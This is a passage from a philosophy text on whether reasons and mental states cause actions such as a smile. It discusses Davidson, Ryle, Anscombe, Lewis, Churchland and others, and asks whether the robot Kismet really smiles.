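Another objection to treating reasons as causes was that causes work according to laws, and there is no law about what people do when they want to please their grandmothers. But we can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson imagines a hurricane that one newspaper reports on page 5 on Tuesday, and a catastrophe that another reports on page 13 on Wednesday. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but nobody should look for a law connecting events reported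 on page 5 with events reported on page 13. If some law covers the two events, it describes them in different terms. In the same way, the laws that connect reasons with actions may belong to neurology or physics and not mention reasons.

These replies remove obstacles to the causal view without giving it much support. Tanney (1995), in *Why Reasons May Not be Causes*, argues that Davidson never provides a positive reason for bringing in causation. This is a little harsh, but Davidson's argument does depend on the alternatives being poor. He said that the best argument for his kind of account, "failing a satisfactory alternative", was that it alone promised to explain the connection between reasons and actions.

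One strong kind of example supports the view that mental states are inner causes. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Davidson observes that such a man can be mistaken about which motive made him do it. If so, there must be a fact about which motive made him do it, beyond the fact that he had both.

Ruth's spontaneous smile was not something she did for a reason, so Davidson's argument does not apply to it directly. But a similar gap exists. She could be pleased to see Tom, and the corners of her mouth could go up just then because a muscle twitched. The rival to the causal view is also weaker here, because pleasure does not explain a spontaneous smile by making it a sensible thing to do. If anything, premise 2 is easier to defend for "I was pleased" than for "I was posing".

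### The climber who lets go

An attitude and a belief can also cause an act in the wrong way. In a 1973 essay, Davidson describes a man who shoots at someone and misses widely, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted his victim dead and fired for that reason, but it is at least doubtful that he killed him intentionally.

The philosopher David Armstrong had proposed that in an intentional act, events must unfold roughly as the agent reasoned they would. The gunman's reasoning involved a bullet but no pigs, so this condition may exclude his case. But Davidson described another case that he thought could not be resolved. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. His want and belief cause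 the same movement they give him a reason to make, but he never decided to let go and did not do so on purpose. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

Suppose Ruth is so pleased to see Tom that she jumps and bites her tongue, and the pain draws back the corners of her mouth. Her pleasure helped to cause the movement, but it would be very misleading for her to tell him, "I smiled because I was pleased."

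Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson claimed only that the right attitude and belief *must* cause the action, not that this is enough. For a full account, Davidson could add that they must cause it "in the right way", but he would then have to say what the right way is, and he wrote that he despaired of doing so. In the introduction to his essays, he admits that this contradicts a footnote in the 1963 paper, which had looked forward to a complete statement of the conditions.

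Speaks describes two responses. One is to leave the details to science. Philosophers who think that seeing a tree involves the tree causing an experience face the same difficulty, and they can let scientists work out how the tree normally causes the experience. The other is to say that the agent's reasons keep guiding the movement in a simple action, such as loosening one's grip, and that the causes follow a plan in a more complicated one. The climber's want sets off the slip but does not guide it. A man who let go deliberately could stop halfway or loosen one hand first.

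None of this refutes Premise 2, which requires only that Ruth's pleasure *helped* to cause the smile. But it does weaken Davidson's argument for the premise. He held that causation distinguishes a reason someone acts on from a reason she merely has. The climber's reason causes his movement but is not the reason for which he acts, so causation cannot be the whole difference. Speaks asks whether leaving the "right way" unexplained makes Davidson's "because" as mysterious as his opponents' version. If guidance is the explanation, the "because" becomes clearer, but the causal view has to assume more about what goes on inside the agent, who must have a state that keeps track of the movement as well as one that starts it.

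### Running from a fire

In *Reason-Explanation and the Contents of Mind* (2005), Tanney goes further and denies that we need to cite hidden states to give someone's reasons. If a woman runs out of a building and a bystander asks why, he is satisfied to learn that the building is on fire, though nobody has told him anything about her state of mind. Tanney accepts that we sometimes have to ask what the woman knew or failed to realise. But she thinks that even then we are working out how it made sense for her to act in those circumstances, not looking for an inner event that caused her to act. She treats the cases where we do look for something hidden as special, and as dependent on the ordinary ones.

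Buckareff and Zhu (2009), in *The Primacy of the Mental in the Explanation of Human Action*, reply that "the building is on fire" would also explain why the alarm is ringing. Unlike the alarm, which only detects smoke, a person responds to how she takes things to be. They give the example of Juan, who eats meat in a steakhouse on one visit and refuses it on another. He may understand his surroundings in the same way both times, but he has become a vegetarian in between, so to explain his refusal we have to mention what he now believes and wants.

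They also argue that many explanations are about the mind even though they contain no mental words. Someone who says that Juan bought a house in the country "because it is secluded" tells us what Juan believed about the house and leaves us to infer that he wanted seclusion. Buckareff and Zhu cite Malle's finding that about 80% of people's explanations of intentional behaviour give the agent's reasons. Most of the rest give the background to those reasons, as when someone says that a woman went to the pub because she is a drunk.

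Peters makes a similar point with a linguistic test in *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*. If someone asks why a woman is running towards the train, "Because that's the way to catch it" is a good answer, but it becomes very odd if the speaker adds "but she doesn't believe it". Peters concludes that the original answer was a kind of shorthand, and that the speaker had already assumed something about the runner's beliefs.

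These replies seem right about belief, since a fire the woman knew nothing about would not explain why she ran. But Ryle attributed beliefs to people too, and he would have said that this woman was ready to shout a warning, to stay out of the lift and to be astonished if told there was no fire. We can't infer from "she believed the building was on fire" that "a hidden state caused her to run" without further argument.

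The figure of 80% does not fill this gap. Malle classes "because the building was on fire" as a belief with the words "she thought" left out, but Tanney reads explanations of this sort differently. Buckareff and Zhu also say that the dispute over whether reasons are causes distracts from their own. So even if they have refuted Tanney completely, they have shown only that we need mental attributions to explain what people do. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so it needs Davidson's argument or something like it.

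### States defined by what they do

If Ruth's pleasure helped cause her smile, premise 4 may seem to follow immediately, because a pattern that includes the smile can't have caused the smile. The same was true of Brad's jealousy.

Armstrong built this idea into the meaning of mental words. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he held that a mental state is a state of a person that is apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour. He disagreed with Ryle about brittle glass, holding that brittleness is the state of the glass that makes it break, not just its tendency to break. That state turned out to depend on the glass's atomic bonds. People could talk about it long before they knew this, because they meant whatever made the glass break. Biologists could likewise talk about genes before they knew about DNA.

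This answers Ryle's point about sugar. Armstrong could agree that people who first called sugar soluble were not describing a hidden process, but they might still have been referring to one.

The American philosopher David Lewis worked out how such definitions could go. His method, which he set out in 1972, begins with things that everyone knows about the mind. Here are three, much simplified:

- When a friend comes into view, a person typically comes to believe that he is there.
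- This belief typically makes her pleased.
- Being pleased typically makes her smile, unless she wants to hide it.

We join these into one statement and replace each mental term with a letter. The result is *there are states x, y and z such that a friend's coming into view typically causes x, x typically causes y, and y typically causes smiling, unless z is also present.* If we write the original statement as T(belief, pleasure, wish to hide), the new one is ∃x∃y∃z T(x, y, z), where ∃x means "there is an x such that". The new statement contains no mental words. We can define being pleased as the state that occupies the place of *y*. If brain scientists find that a certain brain state occupies that place, being pleased is that brain state.

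Lewis compared this to a detective who tells the people gathered in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to commit the murder, and then describes what each did. His listeners understand the story before they learn that X is one of the guests.

Lewis's method avoids the circularity that defeated the attempt to define "pleased" by what Ruth would do, because it defines all the mental words together. It succeeds where the behaviourist failed because its definition mentions states that cause behaviour and one another. On this view, if nothing in Ruth plays even roughly the part of *y*, she is not pleased, however warmly she behaves, so Premise 4 is true by definition.

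Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, used a story in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) to explain how people could have learnt words for hidden causes. He imagines ancestors who can talk only about public things, including what people say and what they are disposed to do. A genius called Jones notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins inside the speaker, with episodes he calls thoughts. He models thoughts on spoken sentences, so a thought can be about the weather and be true or false, but he adds that there is no hidden tongue or inner sound. His theory can explain why a man who has said nothing picks up his umbrella.

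Jones then teaches the theory to others. At first, Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" only after noticing behaviour of his own that anyone else could notice. Jones approves when the remark fits Dick's behaviour and corrects him when it does not. After enough training, Dick can use the theory's language to report what he is thinking without observing himself, and he is usually right.

If this story is coherent, a word can stand for an inner cause even though people learn it in public and apply it to themselves without effort. It does not follow that our own mental words work this way. Lewis accepted that nobody ever invented the theory of mental states, and he called the story a myth. He thought it a good myth if our mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. His claim that they do is about ordinary language, and it might be wrong.

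### What common sense is committed to

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there is no good evidence for this claim in the case of belief. He relies on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two meanings of "cause". An event *depends* on something if it would not have happened without it. Something *produces* an event if it brings the event about.

Curry's niece confessed to her mother that she had done something wrong, because she believed that her mother loved her unconditionally. Without the belief she would not have confessed, so the confession depended on it, and Ryle could happily say so. It is a further claim that the belief was a working part in the mechanism that generated the confession. Curry calls the view that people ordinarily mean this further thing "Davidson's dogma". (As he notes, Davidson's own view was more delicate. He took beliefs to be states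 that are closely associated with the producing causes, which are events such as noticing something.)

Many psychologists who study how people explain behaviour accept the dogma that people think of beliefs as inner causes. Curry found that Malle and others cite Davidson in support of it but report no experiments that test it. Children who can tell that someone has a false belief also tend to be good at reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances, but we should expect this even if they think of behaviour as merely depending on beliefs.

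Some results even seem to favour Ryle. In 2010 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reported experiments on how people judge causes. When an effect depended on two agents who had both acted intentionally, participants rated them about equally as causes, even though a physical process connected only one of them to the effect. When the effect was an accident, the physical process mattered more. Curry takes this to show that people who explain intentional behaviour are not much interested in what produces what. However, Lombrozo's participants were judging whether agents caused outcomes, not whether beliefs caused the agents to act, so the result bears on the question only indirectly.

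Curry still has to answer Davidson's argument that only causation separates the reason someone acts on from the reasons he merely has. Curry's example is Patrick, a graduate student who walks to the fridge for a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink. Patrick believes that Soylent is both filling and delicious. Suppose he goes because it is filling. Curry says that the connection between this reason and the action looks mysterious only because we have not described the action fully. Patrick is walking to the fridge *hungrily*, which is a different action from walking there gluttonously, even if the two would look the same on film. Described this way, the action belongs to the pattern that makes up his belief that Soylent is filling, and not to the pattern that makes up his belief that it is delicious.

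This works well if Patrick would have stayed on the sofa had he thought that Soylent was delicious but not filling. His walk then depended on his belief that Soylent is filling and not on his belief that it is delicious, and we can say so without positing a hidden mechanism. It works less well if either belief alone would have got him up. He would still have walked if he had lacked just one of them, so his walk did not depend on either one singly. Curry then needs some further fact to say that Patrick walked hungrily. He could follow Dennett and deny that there is one. Or he could point to a pang of hunger that got Patrick to his feet, but such a pang is an inner cause. So Davidson's argument is strongest for people with two sufficient reasons, like the man with the hoover, and they may not be common.

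Curry allows that people may have inner causes in mind when they talk about mental states, but he thinks nobody has yet shown that they do. His case is also limited to attitudes like belief. He accepts that even young children understand conscious thoughts and feelings to be inner states that others cannot observe. So if Ruth's "I was pleased" reports a glow that came over her when Tom walked in, ordinary language probably does commit her to something inside, though it probably doesn't if she is describing a readiness to seek him out and stay near him, as Ryle thought.

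### Could all such explanations be false?

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that we may have to give up Premise 1, although it may look like the safest of the four because it requires only that people sometimes smile because they are pleased. Curry quotes his description of common-sense psychology as a theory that "postulates a range of internal states", and notes that Churchland credited Davidson with establishing this. But a theory can postulate things that do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by saying that wood gives off a substance called phlogiston. Nothing even roughly like phlogiston existed, and every explanation that mentioned it was false.

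Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires may well turn out not to exist. He argued that common-sense psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone manages to run and catch a ball. It has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and it shows no sign of fitting with what scientists are learning about the brain. If a better theory replaces it, "Ruth smiled because she was pleased that Tom had come" will turn out to be false, because Ruth was never in the kind of state that "pleased that Tom had come" is supposed to describe.

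A defender can reply that people never used these explanations to account for sleep or for catching balls. They use them to predict, for example, that two friends who agree to meet at a station next Thursday will both be there, and such predictions are usually right. No one can yet predict this from the friends' brains. Churchland could answer that false theories often predict well. For example, astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe could predict where the planets would be. He would be right that predictive success is not proof, but it puts the burden on him to produce a better theory.

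William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a more specific argument in 1990. Like Davidson, they begin with the common-sense assumption that someone can have two reasons for an action but act on only one. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is there. She goes to the office, but may have gone for only one of these reasons. They argue that common sense therefore treats beliefs as separate items, each of which can be active while another is idle.

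They then trained a small neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They fed it coded versions of sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", and adjusted the connections until it correctly classed each one as true or false. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. The connections of the two networks differed throughout, not just in one place where the extra sentence might have been stored. Each network stored all its sentences across the same connections, so it made no sense to ask whether one sentence, and not another, had helped to cause a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory is like this, people have no beliefs of the sort that common sense describes.

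The conclusion depends on that "if", and a network of twenty-one units is a poor guide to a brain. A defender can also distinguish between storing a belief and using it. Each sentence set off its own pattern of activity in the four middle units, and that pattern helped to produce the answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that such patterns last only a moment, whereas people hold beliefs for years. This is a fair point about belief in general, but Davidson needs only an event that brings the belief to bear when someone acts, and a momentary pattern could be such an event.

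Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, suggests a defence that does not depend on how the brain stores anything. He considers an animal that finds rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and catches them by running, digging or keeping still. Someone who knows that it wants rabbits can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow", which no description of a single mechanism would allow. Bennett thinks that talk of wants is out of place when one simple mechanism explains all the behaviour, as when a chameleon flicks out its tongue whenever a fly is at the right distance. On this view, explaining what an animal does by its desire for rabbits can be correct even if no single state inside it is that desire, since true explanations of this kind typically have many mechanisms behind them.

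Only some patterns explain their instances, however. Bennett imagines that Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and that they happen to be all the cities he knows that elect their councils by wards. "He hates cities with wards" is true of every case so far, but it explains none of them and gives us no reason to think that he will hate the next one. The animal's ways of getting rabbits form a pattern that can explain new cases if it has them *because* they get rabbits, whether through evolution or through learning from its successes, since the pattern then supports predictions about those cases. Bennett prefers not to ask whether the animal's desire is a cause.

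This is a good answer to Churchland and to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, because it allows "she was pleased" to be true and informative whatever scientists find in Ruth's head. It helps less with Alice, because her pattern of behaviour includes both reasons for going to the office. If she went for only one of them, we may not be able to tell which from the pattern.

### Which premise each side gives up

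Armstrong and Lewis accept all four premises. Davidson does too, if the inner cause can be the onset of a state or some other event connected with it. Sellars's Jones would accept them too, since he introduced thoughts as causes of speech.

Churchland rejects premise 1. He agrees that everyday explanations refer to inner causes, but he thinks that such causes probably do not exist, so the explanations are false. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would reject the premise for beliefs if the brain turned out to work like their network.

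Curry rejects premise 4, or at least denies that anyone has given grounds to accept it for beliefs. He does not object to premise 2 if "cause" means only that the behaviour would not have occurred otherwise. Dennett also rejects premise 4, because he thinks a real pattern is enough to make the explanation true.

Ryle rejects premise 2 because he does not count dispositions as causes. Tanney rejects it for explanations that give a person's reasons, and Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering in 1963, rejects it for intentions. Bennett thinks we can explain behaviour without deciding whether the premise is true. Buckareff and Zhu also leave it open, but insist that reasons are mental states.

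## Intention, expression and the question "Why?"

When Ruth tells Tom that she was posing for the photograph, she is telling him what she intended. Davidson would look for a want and a belief that caused her smile, and Ryle would look for a readiness to do this sort of thing. Anscombe (1957), a student and translator of Wittgenstein, held instead in *Intention* that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, and that nothing else, inside the agent or outside, has to accompany the action.

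Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, points out that people use the word "intention" in at least three ways. On Monday Ruth may intend to go to a party on Saturday. At the party she may smile with the intention of pleasing her grandmother, and she may smile intentionally. Anscombe wanted one account of how these uses are connected, and she thought it had to start from intentional action.

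### Which "Why?"

People ask "Why?" to find out different things. If a guest says that the wine has run out, someone who asks "Why?" may want his evidence, such as that he has looked in the kitchen. If the lights go out, they want to know the cause, such as a blown fuse. If Ruth suddenly leaves the room, they want to know her reason, perhaps that she is getting her coat. Anscombe meant "Why?" in this last sense.

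An agent can reject this question instead of answering it. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines spraying his lawn with what he thinks is weedkiller. Someone who knows better asks why he is spraying grass killer on his lawn, and he replies, "This is grass killer!?" He has no reason to give, because he did not know he was doing this. If asked why he was spraying the lawn, he would have said he wanted to kill the weeds. So his action is intentional under the description "spraying the lawn" but not under the description "spraying grass killer on the lawn". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who with a single blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

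The question also doesn't apply to some movements that people are aware of but can't help, like the whole-body jerk that sometimes comes as one falls asleep. But it does apply to things people do for no particular reason, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" is a sensible question even if the answer is "None". Anscombe added that if everyone always answered "For no particular reason", there would be no such thing as intentional action.

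This account looks circular, because it explains intentional action through a question that asks for reasons for acting. Anscombe tried to avoid the circle by appealing to what people know without observation. A woman who gets up to open the door has to hear the knock, but she needs no further observation to know that she is opening the door because of it. But a patient whose leg jumps when the doctor taps her knee has to find out by observation that the tap made it jump.

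Speaks argues that this fails to separate the two kinds of case. A dizzy person may feel the dizziness making her fall, and so know both that she is falling and why, but she isn't falling intentionally. He also doubts that such knowledge could make an action intentional. If someone asks how I know, without looking, that I am walking to the fridge, the natural answer is that I am doing it on purpose. That seems right, so we should take the "Why?" test as a description of what intentional actions are like rather than as a definition.

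### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The people in the house lead a great state and are engaged in mass murder. The poisoner hopes that better people will take power once they are dead, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says that he is filling the cistern, and if we ask why he is doing that, he says that he is poisoning the household. This gives four descriptions:

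- A: moving his arm up and down
- B: pumping water
- C: filling the cistern
- D: poisoning the household

Each description after the first gives his purpose in doing what the previous one describes. We can therefore go down the list by asking "Why?" and back up it by asking "How?" He is poisoning the household by filling the cistern, filling the cistern by pumping, and pumping by moving his arm. The last answer could also replace the earlier ones, since "I'm poisoning the household" would explain why he is moving his arm. Anscombe held that the man is performing one action with four descriptions, not four actions.

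Many other things are true of him. His arm may be casting a shadow on some rocks, and the pump may be clicking in a certain rhythm. But he isn't pumping in order to cast the shadow, or casting the shadow in order to pump, so these descriptions don't belong in the order.

The man cannot put just anything in the order by saying so. According to Anscombe, someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot calmly agree that the first won't bring about the second. If a neighbour tells the man that the pipe to the cistern is broken, he can dispute it, stop, or say that he was pumping for some other reason. If he says "Yes, I know" and just keeps pumping, he is not pumping to fill the cistern.

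Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his usual job for his usual pay. If this is true, Anscombe says, he fills the cistern intentionally but does not poison the household intentionally, even though he knows that he is poisoning it, though this would be a poor defence in court. However, a man who wanted the household dead could not make this true by telling himself that he was only earning his wages. Anscombe thought it absurd that people could determine what they intend by making little speeches in their heads.

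Anscombe uses the example of a man pumping water as part of her case against treating intention as an extra feature of an action. If some feature of the man, present while he pumps, made what he does intentional, it would have to do so under the description "filling the cistern" but not under "casting a shadow". The state of his muscles can't do this, because they could be in the same state if he were pumping for exercise. A remark he makes to himself can't do it either, because he could make the same remark as a joke.

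Speaks replies that the argument works only against features with no built-in connection to the description. A causal theorist such as Davidson can suggest that an intention *to fill the cistern* makes the difference, and it is no accident that this intention goes with that description. In later work, which Singh quotes, Anscombe answered that we can define such a state only by describing the action, so it is not separate from the action and could not cause it. But this is not a strong reply, because we can pick out a separate cause by describing its effects, as doctors did with polio.

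Davidson's climber is a better case for Anscombe. If someone asks him why he let go of the rope, he can truthfully say that he didn't let go and that his nerves made his hands slip. Because he rejects the question, Anscombe can correctly conclude that he did not let go intentionally, without having to say how a want must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. She thought that nobody would find the "right" causal connection, because whatever connection Davidson proposed, we could still ask whether the man had acted for the sake of the end. But Singh mentions an argument that views like hers face a similar problem.

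### Knowing without looking

Anscombe claimed that the man at the pump knows what he is doing without observing himself. She began with the position of our limbs. A man usually knows that his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle. She then made the bolder claim that people also know in this way what they are doing in the world, such as painting a wall yellow.

One explanation of how people know what they are doing is that they feel their own bodies moving. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, argues that this feeling cannot fully explain the knowledge. A teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she picks up the chalk. Feedback from her muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach her brain, so it arrives too late to be the source of this knowledge. The feedback is also about her muscles, and she can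 know that she is writing a date without knowing which muscles she is using.

Anscombe called what the teacher has "practical knowledge" and, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". She meant a "formal cause", Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than something that sets the arm in motion. A man waving his hand might be trying to get a friend's attention or to drive off a wasp, and the movement could be the same in both cases. On Singh's reading, if he is waving to get his friend's attention, that is because he understands himself to be doing so. His understanding helps to determine what the wave is, whereas an onlooker's knowledge of it depends on what is there to see.

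The obvious objection is that he may be wrong. If the pipe has burst, the man at the pump is not filling the cistern, though he sincerely says that he is. It seems to follow that even when the pipe is sound, he can know that he is filling the cistern only if someone has checked. Speaks discusses another example that raises the same problem. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, and has no idea whether the tenth is legible until he looks. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally, but he did not know that he was doing it.

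Anscombe replies with the example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine. The detective's list is then wrong, and he should correct it. The shopper's list is fine. His mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. In the same way, when the pipe has burst, the man at the pump has failed to do what he meant to do, but he hasn't misobserved anything.

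This explains why a mistake about one's own action is a different kind of mistake from an onlooker's. But it doesn't yet show that the man has knowledge, because nobody can learn from a shopping list what is in the basket. Newstead addresses this by pointing out that knowledge can be fallible. People are entitled to trust their eyes unless they have a reason not to, and likewise they are entitled to assume they are doing what they intend. Someone who has recently been paralysed has a reason for doubt, but most people do not. Anscombe also thought failures have to be the exception, because if people hardly ever did what they took themselves to be doing, we could not say what they intended.

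Others have weakened Anscombe's claim. The philosopher Kieran Setiya suggests that whenever someone acts intentionally, she believes she is doing at least one of the things she is in fact doing. The man with the carbon copies, for example, at least believes that he is writing. Ozaltun, by contrast, thinks it is a mistake to read Anscombe as describing knowledge that is independent of what actually happens.

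Ozaltun may well be right about what Anscombe meant, but the more modest claim is easier to believe. The man's confidence that the cistern is filling surely comes partly from having seen the pump work before, but he doesn't need observation to know that he is trying to fill it. Ruth also doesn't need a mirror to know that she is posing for the camera, though she may have to see the photograph to learn whether she managed to look happy.

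People can also be wrong about *why* they are doing something, which is a more serious problem. Singh explains that, for Anscombe, a reason is a consideration that makes sense of the action from the agent's own point of view. If a patient accepts after years of psychoanalysis that he acted from a motive he had never suspected, she denies that he has discovered his reason, though he may have discovered a cause. It seems to follow that the man who hoovers early cannot be sincerely mistaken when he says he does it because he will have no time later. This is hard to accept if he has plenty of time later and hoovers early only when his neighbour is at home. Speaks sees no way for Anscombe to account for self-deception. Davidson can explain it easily, because on his view a want can cause what a man does whether or not he knows about it.

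### A different "Why?" for smiles

Anscombe says little about smiles, and mentions facial expressions mainly to contrast them with actions. An action can be intentional under one description and not another, but a face is not sad under one description and cheerful under another. In *Spontaneous Expression and Intentional Action* (*Inquiry*, 2020), the philosopher Stina Bäckström applies Anscombe's method to smiling and crying. She argues that a spontaneous smile is not an intentional action, but that a different kind of "Why?" applies to it.

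When we ask someone why she is smiling or crying, our question resembles Anscombe's "Why?" in some ways. We put it to her rather than to an observer, we do not expect a physiological answer, and she can answer without observing herself. But it allows different answers, because nobody can explain a spontaneous expression by giving a further goal.

Bäckström shows this with imaginary conversations. A friend finds her crying in the kitchen and asks why, and she says that she is making dinner. The friend asks whether making dinner makes her sad. She says no, but she is hungry. The friend asks whether she is so hungry and exhausted that she is crying about it. She says no, she is just preparing dinner. She has told her friend what she is trying to do, but this doesn't explain her tears, and naming some other activity wouldn't explain them either.

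In another version, she says that she is practising for a play at work. This explains the tears, but the friend's question no longer applies, because the friend had assumed that the crying was genuine and wanted to know what was upsetting her. In a third version she is chopping onions, and the question does not apply here either, because her tears are real but do not express anything.

Ruth's three answers to Tom work in the same way. "I was pleased to see you" answers the question he presumably had in mind. "I was posing for the photograph" corrects his assumption that the smile was spontaneous and gives a purpose, so it answers Anscombe's "Why?" instead. If she says "A muscle twitched", neither question applies. Bäckström accepts that the line between genuine and performed expressions isn't always clear, and Ruth might begin by posing and then find that she is enjoying herself.

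Explanations of spontaneous expressions can also form a series. A woman is crying because of a television programme. A man in it reminded her of her father, whom she misses. "I miss my father" could have been her first answer, just as "I'm poisoning the household" could have been the pumping man's. To work backwards from that answer to the programme, we would ask why she misses her father so much today, not *how* she is missing him, because the programme isn't her method of missing him.

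We can also ask whether her tears are appropriate. Her brother might say that their father was cruel and doesn't deserve them, and someone else might call the brother callous. Nobody could argue like this about tears from an onion, though they might suggest a way to prevent them. In Ruth's case, the sister who can't stand Tom may think that Ruth shouldn't be pleased to see him.

Bäckström concludes that a person's understanding of her own smile, like Anscombe's practical knowledge, is the formal cause of what is understood. Her examples show that "I was pleased to see you" and "a muscle twitched" explain in different ways. But a causal theorist can agree and still say that the first explanation is true only if Ruth's pleasure helped to produce the smile.

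AK, the girl who laughed when her surgeon stimulated her brain, gave the right sort of answer when she told the surgeons that they were funny. It made sense of her laughter, and she didn't have to study herself to give it. But she was wrong about what had made her laugh. Bäckström allows that people can be confused or deceive themselves about this. In an earlier article, *Expression and Self-Consciousness* (2016), she argues that expressions differ from reflexes in that we are *capable* of knowing our own smiles in a self-conscious way, and someone with a capacity may fail to use it properly on a particular occasion. So her account explains what kind of answer Tom is asking for, but not what makes Ruth's answer true.

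### The surroundings of a smile

Wittgenstein thought that whether a movement of the mouth is a smile depends on what goes on around it. *Can a Robot Smile?* (Proudfoot, 2013) brings together his scattered remarks on the subject. In one, he imagines a face that has only five positions and snaps straight from one to the next. He doubts that its fixed smile would really be a smile, because he might not be able to react to it as he does to a smile, for example by smiling himself. He thought that a friendly expression has to be variable and a little irregular.

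The meaning of a smile also depends on its setting. Wittgenstein points out that we can take the same picture of a smiling face as kind if we imagine the person looking at a child at play, and as malicious if we imagine him looking at an enemy in pain. Similarly, if a man's face and body showed sorrow and joy alternately, in time with the ticking of a clock, we would not say that he was sad and happy by turns, because grief is a pattern that extends over a longer stretch of a person's life.

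Wittgenstein similarly wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that an intention is embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions. If the game of chess did not exist, nobody could intend to play it, whatever was going on in their mind. By the same reasoning, Ruth could not have posed for a photograph in 1500, even if her face and brain had been in exactly the same state as at the party.

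This counts against the view that an intention is an inner item that would be the same intention in any surroundings, but it does not show that there is no inner item. A banknote is a piece of paper in someone's pocket, though it would not be a banknote if there were no banks. Similarly, Ruth's intention could be a state of her brain that counts as the intention to pose only because there are cameras and people who like photographs.

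Wittgenstein, Anscombe's teacher, had spoken of the "natural expression" of an intention, giving the example of a cat stalking a bird. Anscombe objected, as Aucouturier (2021) explains, that emotions have natural expressions but intentions have only conventional ones. By an expression of intention she meant something like the words "I'm going to catch that bird", which a cat cannot say. We can still see what the cat is about to do, and Richter (2020) argues that we can sometimes see what an individual intends just by watching how it behaves.

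### Can Kismet smile?

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a good test of these ideas. It has large, childlike features, some ability to see and hear, and a control system with parts that Breazeal labelled "drives" and "emotions". It may put on a happy face when someone comes into view after it has had nothing to look at, and a sad one when someone takes away its toy. People respond to it readily. When one man put his face very close to the robot's, it drew back, looking and sounding annoyed. He rolled his chair back about three feet and apologised.

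Breazeal usually put quotation marks around Kismet's "emotions", but left them off when she wrote that it smiled. Proudfoot thinks this confuses two senses of "smile". In the *anatomical* sense, a smile is just an arrangement of features. An emoticon smiles in this sense, and so does a patient whose orthodontist has told her to smile into the mirror. In the *embedded* sense, a smile has a meaning that comes from its place in human life. Proudfoot holds that Kismet smiles only in the anatomical sense. Its expressions are few and regular, and they have very little context. Its smile is not friendly, kind or malicious, because the robot does nothing else that would make it so.

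She thinks that a feeling is neither enough to make a movement a smile nor necessary for one, since an insincere smile is still a smile. Her argument is therefore not that the robot feels nothing. On her view, Ruth would have been smiling in the full sense even if she had been posing, because smiling for a photograph or a grandmother has a point even when the smile is posed.

Babies are the biggest problem for Proudfoot. According to the standard view in psychology, babies smile socially by about two months, and some studies report social smiles in newborns. But a baby of two months is not yet friendly, kind or malicious either, so by the test that Kismet fails, the baby doesn't smile. Proudfoot sees the difficulty and softens the requirement. A baby's expressions vary more than Kismet's and occur in many more situations. Wittgenstein also allowed that a baby who stares at something and reaches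 for it is expressing a desire, so perhaps a baby can have primitive emotions and express them in a primitive way. This is sensible, but it makes embedding a matter of degree. She then needs another reason to say that Kismet does not smile at all, rather than that it smiles even more primitively than a baby.

Proudfoot also treats the claim about variability as a prediction about how people react to faces, which experiments could test. If people who knew Kismet well kept smiling back at it just as they do at one another, this would count against her claim. Some people have already mirrored the robot's behaviour. She regards such reactions as misplaced anthropomorphism, and she may be right, since children talk to dolls. But if she dismissed every such reaction, no experiment could count against her claim, so she would have to say in advance which ones matter.

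Another challenge concerns her description of smiling as a "complex conventional gesture" that people learn through training. *What's in a Smile?* argues that genuine smiles are neither natural nor conventional, because the distinction does not apply to them. If so, training cannot be what separates people from Kismet. This would not affect the argument based on the richness of human surroundings.

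Proudfoot's conclusion is about Kismet and machines like it. By her own standards, a robot with a full range of mobile expressions and a complicated life among people might really smile, so such a robot would not refute her. But making a robot's signals clearer would not be enough for it to really smile. In *Must Expression Be Instrumental?* (2021), Bäckström argues against the theory that expressions are signals designed to convey information about mental states. Breazeal designed Kismet's displays to convey such information, but if Bäckström is right, a display can do this perfectly without being an expression.

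### Intentions as plans

On Monday, Ruth intends to go to the party on Saturday. Anscombe's method is less helpful here because Ruth is not yet acting on her intention, so there is no action for the question "Why?" to apply to. Anscombe knew that someone can form an intention and never act on it. She thought such cases tempt philosophers to look for intention only in the mind, when they should look first at what people do.

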